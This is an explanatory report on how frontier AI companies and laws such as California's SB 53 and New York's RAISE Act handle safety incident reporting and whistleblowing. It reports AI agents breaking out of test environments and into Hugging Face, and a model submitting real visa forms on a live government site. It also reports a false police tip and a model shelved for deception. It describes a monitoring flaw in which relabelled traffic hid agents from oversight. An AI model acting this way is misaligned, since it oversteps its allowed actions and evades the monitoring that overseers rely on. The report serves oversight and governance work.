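# Safety incident reporting at frontier AI companies: what is reported, to whom, and how broken commitments are recorded

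## What an AI safety incident is and how a report of one travels

AI safety incident reporting is the practice of passing information about failures of AI systems, and of the controls around them, to people who can act on it. Those people may be managers inside the company, outsiders affected by the failure, government agencies, other developers or the public. Aviation and nuclear power have long had such reporting systems, but the practice is new in AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws. In 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own through tools such as a web browser or a command line) broke out of test environments at several companies. *AI Goes Off Script*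 (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still largely decide how, when and what to report after such episodes. Governments want that to change. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's AI regulation.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are responsible for most of the reporting. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Laws usually define them by the computing power they use in training. A frontier developer typically publishes a safety framework, a policy that names the dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as the ability to help build biological weapons, and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy.

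A few of the promises in these frameworks concern governments. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's second tier of protections. Google DeepMind made a weaker promise, an "aim" to share information with authorities about a model that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both promises concern what a model can do. For incidents that have already happened, the institute found no published reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI in late 2025.

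### What counts as an incident

There is no agreed definition, and the main candidates differ over whether anyone has to get hurt.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident in *Name it to tame it* as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. It lists four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms but has not is an AI hazard.

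The AI Incident Database, a public archive that takes submissions from anyone, uses a looser definition of an incident. Its editors record "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played an important part. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, use a robot to explain near harm. If the robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as near harm because something independent of the system prevented the injury. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, since the safeguard was built in.

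NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency, has no harm test at all. The three agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed, either to mark out the task or to keep humans in oversight. It counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near miss is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. (The agencies write "super intelligence" for advanced AI throughout, following the current administration's usage.)

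The database's editors use "near miss" for an event that came close to causing harm, while the federal agencies use it for one that came close to a loss of control, regardless of harm. If an agent breaks out of its test environment and moves around without damaging anything, that is a full control incident under the federal definition and at most a hazard under the OECD's. Quite possibly, the database's editors would not list it as an incident at all.

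A case from 2026 shows how much the definitions can differ. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. To Hoefer, this looks a lot like a control incident. Under the OECD's definitions, it is hard to find any realized harm, and it is debatable whether harm was even near, because the forms were incomplete.

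When the same failure happens twenty times, it could count as one incident or twenty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count repeated failures among the field's unsolved questions. Any claim that AI incidents are rising or falling depends on such choices.

The definition matters more in law, because it determines who must report. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state rules on data breaches. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the encryption key was also taken. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. The legal categories for AI, California's "critical safety incident" and the EU's "serious incident", are both much narrower than the federal control incident.

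### The AI system as source or as target

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or the information on it is the target of theft, corruption or disruption, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. NIST staff were already using a version of this distinction in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separated "AI as the object" (theft of a model, poisoning of its training data) from "AI as the subject" (misuse or malfunction). Their working definition of the second category required harm, which the October guidance replaced with the crossing of a boundary.

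One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's server without being told to has caused a control incident, and the server's owner has suffered a cybersecurity incident. But a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) causes only a cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes unauthorized payments, moves physical machinery or writes to strangers may cause a control incident without attacking any computer.

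The agencies leave out actions that an attacker directed. Their main example is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or document and the agent mistakes it for a command. Another is a backdoored model, which someone has altered so that it misbehaves on cue. In both cases the agent followed instructions from the wrong person, so the agencies do not treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer says that attacks and control incidents can produce similar headlines but are very different, because nobody asked the system to misbehave in a control incident.

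There are practical reasons to separate safety incidents from security incidents. Wei and Heim note that engineers can often patch a security hole, whereas a model's own misbehaviour is probabilistic and harder to fix at the level of the model. Other developers also need the details of a safety failure to learn from it, but publishing the details of an unpatched security hole helps attackers. However, the distinction depends on the cause of an incident, which is often the last thing investigators establish. The first log entries may look the same whether an agent improvised or followed a command that someone had planted.

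### Safety incidents and governance incidents

All of these definitions cover events involving an AI system. A safety incident is something that a model or a security control did. A governance incident occurs when the company itself departs from a procedure or commitment, usually one in its own safety framework, and it can happen without any misbehaviour by a model.

Safety incidents and governance incidents can happen independently. Suppose a hypothetical company's framework promises that a safety officer will sign off a test for weapons-related capabilities before any model goes to customers. In March the officer signs and the company follows every procedure, but during a later test an agent finds an unknown flaw in the environment meant to contain it and emails a stranger. This is a safety incident, although the company broke no promise. In June, under pressure to launch, the company releases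 its next model three days before the officer signs. This is a governance incident because the company broke its promise, but it is not a safety incident, since the test finds no problems and the model behaves well.

The June release would not count as an incident under any definition above, because it caused no harm and no agent did anything it wasn't instructed to do. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors not to record an event merely because an AI company is involved. The ordinary US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the October guidance quotes for comparison, comes closer to covering the release because it includes violations of security policies and procedures as well as damage. Wei and Heim mention procedural violations as one possible basis for a reporting threshold, alongside outcomes and system behaviour, but say it is unclear which approach suits AI. Leaving out procedural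 violations matters because a skipped step that did no damage is often the only warning that the step is easy to skip.

### From detection to publication

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguished three often-confused activities in its slides for a federal workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuous exchange among many parties to prevent incidents. Incident response means containing an event and recovering from it. Incident reporting, in the Forum's sense, is a formal notice to a public authority, normally one-way and due within a set time. A report in the wider sense passes through all three activities, in roughly the order described below, though a company may well be shutting an agent down while it is still working out whom to tell.

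An incident report begins with detection. Sidhu and colleagues describe layers of automated monitoring: fast classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs in real time, slower and more thorough checks on whatever the classifiers flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Automated monitoring misses a good deal. In one study of generative AI services in the cloud, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. This is why federal advice is for companies to open a channel through which outsiders can report what an agent has done to them.

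Staff then triage the reports by weeding out false alarms and giving each real event a severity level, which determines who hears about it and how fast. Each company uses its own judgment because no standard scale exists. The federal agencies advise companies to write severity criteria, and they list common severity scores as future work.

Serious cases then go to more senior staff, a step called internal escalation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call across several functions. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported having a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster.

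If an incident affected someone outside the company, the company should tell them. In July 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. According to Hoefer, the company detected this in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticized a delay of roughly two months. Nearly all of that delay came before detection, so a deadline that starts on the day of discovery would not have shortened it.

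Reports to government usually have a deadline, and a short deadline makes it hard to give a full account. One solution is to report in phases, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. A developer that has signed the code sends a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the matter. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should first decide what action a report is meant to drive, then set the deadline and the questions accordingly. US cybersecurity rules did not develop that way. By the government's own count, 22 federal agencies require incident reports, on 13 separate forms, and only three of the agencies accept another agency's form.

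Investigators try to establish why the event happened. They need technical records (what the agent did, which tools and permissions it had) and organizational ones (who approved what, which safeguards were supposed to be in place). Sidhu and colleagues point out that the organizational records let investigators see whether a gap in procedure contributed, so a safety incident can turn out at this stage to contain a governance incident. The company mostly decides who investigates. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, describes the inquiries into some of the recent agent break-outs as voluntary and limited, with important questions left open.

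Publication is the last step, if it happens at all. Anthropic and OpenAI have for some time published regular reports on criminals and state-backed groups who misuse their models. The public record is patchier on failures of the companies' own controls. GovAI notes that people learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators.

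### Who receives a report, and what they can do with it

Wei and Heim group the possible responses to a report into four types: sharing the information within the field, disclosing it to the public, auditing the company, and taking regulatory action. Not every recipient can do all four.

| Recipient | What it can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The company's leadership | Stop a test, withdraw a model, change the controls | Also decides, in many cases, whether anyone else finds out |
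| The affected party | Check its own systems, undo damage, complain or sue | Often depends on the company for notice |
| A regulator | Audit, order changes, impose penalties | The threat of penalties discourages candour |
| A public agency without regulatory powers | Pool reports, look for patterns, circulate lessons | Cannot compel a repair |
| Other developers | Look for the same weakness in their own systems | Are competitors of the company that reports |
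| A public database | Keep a lasting record that anyone can search | Sees only what has already become public |

Reports required by law go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) in California and to the AI Office, a body of the European Commission, in the EU. Developers also share some information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, which takes no part in mandatory reporting. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot of an international reporting channel in October 2026 so that lessons from serious incidents would not stay within one country or company (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Hoefer mentions other readers of incident reports, including evaluators who want real behaviour to test for, insurers who want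 to know which controls reduce risk, and courts.

Who receives the reports largely determines what a reporting system is for. Wei and Heim looked at nine safety-critical industries and concluded that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching lessons and holding companies accountable, because the two aims require conflicting designs. Companies will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them, but an agency without that power has little means of getting a reluctant company to report.

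Four views of how AI reporting should work differ largely on this point. Some people want the law to require reports of only the gravest events, so that companies know exactly what they must report and authorities are not overwhelmed by minor cases. Others prefer voluntary disclosure under government guidance, which agencies can revise as the technology changes. GovAI favours broader reporting, in which companies also report near misses and independent investigators examine what went wrong. A fourth group, following the model of aviation, would let people report in confidence, without blame, to a body that has no power to punish them.

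## How concerns and incidents are escalated inside AI companies

Inside an AI company, a monitoring system or an employee can raise a safety concern. Automated alerts go to the staff on duty, who try to contain the problem and report it to more senior staff if it is serious. Employees' concerns often follow the same route, but a concern about a decision that senior people have already made needs a different one. Companies have published much more about how employees can raise concerns than about what staff do with alerts.

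### From an alarm to a decision

A monitor can raise an alert only if it can see what the agent is doing. In March 2026, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws found. Monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic and hide it from the monitor.

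Triage and escalation can fail even when the monitor works perfectly, so Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to test the whole process, including whether staff review flags and pass them on.

An employee usually raises a concern first with colleagues or a manager. If that doesn't resolve it, the employee can file a formal report, by name or anonymously. Whoever receives the report should check for conflicts of interest, gather documents, interview the people involved, decide whether anyone broke a rule and tell the employee the outcome. Serious findings go to the board. The employee can also go to a government agency, though the legal protection for doing so depends on the place, the job and the subject of the report.

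### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on how to report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy a year earlier, after a scandal over its non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic was the first to publish without such pressure, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies and reviews the companies' policies.

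Anthropic wrote the policy for its employees and board members. AIWI thought it also covered research partners and organizations that evaluate Anthropic's models, but was unsure of the exact scope. People who want to report anonymously use a tool from an outside company, NAVEX. Under the December 2025 version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan.

This officer has a lot of power over the decisions that people are likely to complain about. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, makes judgment calls about what the policy means, and receives reports that the company has broken it. Suppose an employee believes that Anthropic released a model without a risk analysis that the policy required. The officer may have approved the release because they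 read the policy as not requiring one. If the employee reports the release to the officer, the officer has to judge whether that reading was right.

The December 2025 policy sent reports about the officer's own conduct to Anthropic's president, but this helped only if the reporter framed the complaint as one about the officer. The July 2026 rules go further by requiring that staff have more than one choice of recipient, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Staff can therefore bypass the officer without accusing the officer of anything. When a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, though the wording does not rule out a board member who is also an executive.

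Anthropic commits to investigating each report promptly, correcting any problem it confirms, and documenting both the report and the findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and "may provide public notice".

Anthropic also promises to protect people who report concerns from retaliation. It says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The December 2025 policy described internal reports of noncompliance as legally protected, although AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic was relying on.

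The policy does not cover other violations of law or misconduct unrelated to the RSP. Anthropic said that other policies covered these, but it had not published those policies. A practice that the RSP permits also does not count as noncompliance, even if an employee thinks it is dangerous. Employees do seem to have a way to report such concerns. Anthropic's answers to a company survey, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), describe an internal policy that also covers credible safety concerns where no specific rule has been broken, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements to regulators or the public.

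### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers everything from embezzlement to unsafe models, and it applies to contractors as well as employees. But OpenAI handles misconduct concerns differently from AI safety concerns.

OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews people. The reporter gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances.

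At OpenAI, AI safety concerns go to the Compliance team, which reviews them with subject experts. The first example OpenAI gives of such a concern is noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The reviewers may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter. Otherwise, they may escalate it to senior leadership, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation". The company sets no deadlines for the review and promises only to tell the person who raised the concern when it is over.

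An employee who sees a broken commitment may not know which procedure applies, because that can depend on intent. Suppose a framework required a safety officer to sign off on a model before release, but the model went out three days before the officer signed. If a manager knowingly skipped the signature, this would be misconduct, and an investigator would establish the facts. If the launch team misread the calendar, it would probably be a safety concern, and reviewers would ask whether the right decision-makers had enough information. That question makes sense when two researchers honestly disagree about a risk, since a compliance officer is in no position to overrule either of them. It is less suitable for a broken commitment, because the right people can have enough information and still decide to break one.

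Employees can raise either kind of concern anonymously through OpenAI's Integrity Line, which has been available 24 hours a day since April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). The company still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged OpenAI's expanded policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. By AIWI's preliminary count, OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI made on the earlier version. But AIWI found no way for reporters to appeal an outcome, and little detail on how independent the Compliance team is from lawyers, personnel staff and executives.

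### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In January 2026 AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind had pointed the Future of Life Institute to Google's public code of conduct, and said that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing and that staff could use them to report violations of its safety framework anonymously. Meta is not among the five companies in the institute's table of answers.

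Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all told the institute that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management without asking permission. This would be an important safeguard, but outsiders can't check the claim against the policies of companies that keep them private.

xAI told the institute that its unpublished policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations. In December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) went a bit further and let employees report departures from the framework anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". That sentence is gone from xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30. The newer document lists "employee escalation" as one way in which the company's risk owners, the people responsible for particular risks, may learn of an incident. The others include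 internal tests, automated alerts, feedback from users and public comments on X.

Much of what xAI says it will do next is discretionary. Its 2025 framework says that if an imminent threat warrants it, "we may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies". The 2026 version replaces this with a firmer but narrower promise to send authorities the incident report when the law requires one. It also says xAI will investigate the causes of critical incidents. However, if keeping a system running would materially and unjustifiably raise a risk, "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and afterwards "we may perform a post-mortem". An employee could not easily show that xAI had broken either of the last two statements, because doing nothing would be consistent with both.

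| Company | Published procedure for employees' concerns | Who receives a safety concern | What the reporter is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of the RSP | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a board member if the report is about the officer | No timetable in the RSP |
| OpenAI | Yes, for misconduct and AI safety | The Compliance team | When the review has ended |
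| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct only | Set out in internal policies | Set out in internal policies |
| Meta | None as of January 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| xAI | None; the framework mentions "employee escalation" | Risk owners, for incidents | Not public |

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and a large one as a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers are also covered but have fewer duties.

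The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), lets "covered employees" use this channel to report a violation of SB 53's rules for frontier developers, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing.

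AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's published policy to monthly updates during an investigation, quarterly reports to directors, or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but its employees cannot tell from the policy.

Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, explains that this restriction matters less for reports of legal violations, because California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports one to a government agency or to a suitable person inside the company. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to breach its own published safety framework or to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. An engineer with no safety duties could therefore report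 the hypothetical early release to the state's attorney general, even though the company would not have to report it to the state because it must report only critical safety incidents.

Employees who see a danger but no violation have less protection. SB 53 then protects only covered employees, and only if the danger comes from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI contrasts this with New York's whistleblower law, which protects reports of serious danger to even one person. California's rules don't protect contractors or outside evaluators, although AI companies often use both for safety testing.

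*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A California Assembly committee's analysis of one set of amendments warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the changes had gone into print only late the week before.

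In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that the definition of a covered employee excludes many well-qualified people, and predicts long and expensive litigation over its wording. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most permanent employees whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps information security staff too. Both agree that it excludes contractors, which is a serious gap however the courts read the definition.

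The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit from the employee is a bigger threat than the fine, because once the employee shows that protected reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

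AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy. SB 53 requires developers to post or send employees a notice of their rights. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the Californian and European rules for staff at AI companies.

There is no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it as of January 2026, according to AIWI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* reports that the bill would protect employees and independent contractors, whether they reported internally or externally. It would cover reports of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and of security lapses that could let someone steal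 AI technology. Luskin adds that the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount, and that it would void agreements forcing whistleblowers into private arbitration, which SB 53 allows.

Federal law can make it risky to report only to one's employer. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have also reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

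### Escalation by evaluators working inside a company

Outside evaluators who work inside a company will also find problems that need action. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues published a proposal for how this should work, which includes a route for escalating findings.

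Under one proposal, each company would name a senior employee responsible for safety, who must review the evaluators' findings and oversee the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go above that person to the board or another oversight body. At OpenAI this could be the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board. As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns that the company has failed to address would go to a government body.

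The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, so they would not have to rely on the company to pass on their findings. The company could redact the report only to protect sensitive information, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. The company would then publish a plan for acting on the recommendations. Ordinary employees have none of these powers, but SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation, so their contract would have to. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on legal protections and access rights before the work begins.

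Moving government to the end of the route means that if the senior employee and the board both accept a risk, officials may learn of it only from the next quarterly report, perhaps in redacted form. The proposal does not yet specify how serious or how old a concern should be before an evaluator can go directly to the authorities.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can stop a release because of bad test results, without anyone filing a complaint. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and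 had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment thresholds. In August it told reporters that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it.

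It is not publicly known whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed that evaluation or a later one, or by how much. It is also not known who made the final decision, whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee took part, or whether anyone at the company argued for releasing the model. The case shows that test results can reach people with the power to stop a release, and that those people sometimes act on them at a commercial cost. It provides little evidence of what would have happened if the safety staff had wanted to stop the release and the leadership had not.

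### Are internal channels enough?

The main arguments for relying on internal channels are speed and knowledge. Colleagues can judge a worrying test result in an afternoon, while an outside agency would first have to learn how the system works. OpenAI tells its staff that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary meetings because resolving them takes a lot of context. Insiders also seem to prefer internal channels. AIWI cites 2021 SEC figures in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first.

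The people who receive a report may have made the decision it concerns. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer both approves deployments and receives reports of noncompliance. At OpenAI, the Compliance team can close a safety concern on the grounds that the appropriate people are already dealing with it. LawAI sees a similar problem when a company's lawyers run the reporting channel, because the lawyers' duty is to the company rather than to the whistleblower.

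Employees who report internally also risk retaliation. AIWI notes that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who first reported internally. Compared with the 75% figure, this would mean that internal reporters suffer retaliation about six times as often as people who go straight to the authorities. That estimate is very rough, because the two percentages describe different groups and a company cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

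Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who says he repeatedly complained to supervisors that the company was neglecting safety. Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leadership.

Internal channels probably work well for problems that leaders don't know about and would want to fix. They are much less reliable when leaders know about a risk and have accepted it. A second recipient helps only if that person is independent of the decision. Anthropic's July 2026 rules are better on this point than its earlier ones, but the chief executive shares the final say on risk with the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the alternative executive may well report to the chief executive. SB 53's rule that directors must see every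 report each quarter is harder to get around, but it covers only large developers and does not require the directors to act. Figures on how many reports each company receives and upholds, and how many reporters later complain of retaliation, would help show how well these channels work. According to AIWI, no AI company published such figures as of December 2025.

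## The case for legal duties limited to serious incidents

Company leaders who have knowingly accepted a risk have little reason to tell outsiders when something goes wrong, but the law can force them to. On one view, the law should require reports of only the most serious incidents and leave other reporting to companies' judgment. California, New York and the European Union have all written reporting duties of roughly this kind.

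### California's SB 53

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Before he signed it, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended that September.

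Frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

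To count as catastrophic, a risk must meet the same threshold as in the whistleblower rules (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

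A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. The report can be short. OES's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may file an amended report.

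If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. This deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The committee's analysis gives the example of a developer that detects its model helped develop a bioweapon. But until the weapon hurts someone, that event doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident, so the developer may not be required to report it. The developer would very probably call the police anyway.

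Members of the public can also report incidents to OES, which must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review those from the public. OES and the attorney general may pass developers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

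The public will see very little of what is reported, because incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. OES must instead produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information, omitting anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the law covers so few companies, OES may struggle to say anything useful about an incident without revealing which company was involved.

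Large frontier developers also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, and only OES staff with a specific need to know may see them. They give the state some information about models that no customer has used yet. However, they cover risks the company foresees, so they need not include any particular failure that has occurred.

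A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Kodama and Chen quote the penalty clause, which names only large developers. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for them.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own, broader definition of a critical safety incident. In FindLaw's copy of the chapter, theft of a model's weights counts even if it damages only property, and the model need not be a frontier model. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects but does not change what companies must report.

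### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Descriptions of the earlier version of New York's RAISE Act are now wrong on several points. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million. Reports now go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services rather than to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

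The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident in the same four parts as California's law, almost word for word. It also has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, but developers must report other incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days.

The two states also count their deadlines from different points. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes a memo in which Hochul described a deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Under that wording alone, a company could postpone the deadline by postponing the determination. New York's final text adds another starting point, when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Presumably the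 deadline runs from whichever comes first, although the text joins the two only with "or". California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, and the reporting section does not specify whether a company discovers an incident when it sees the event or when it realizes that the event qualifies.

Hochul also promised in her memo that if an unaffiliated third party had modified a developer's model, the developer's report could describe the limits of what it knew. The final text does not say this, though developers may amend their reports, as they can in California.

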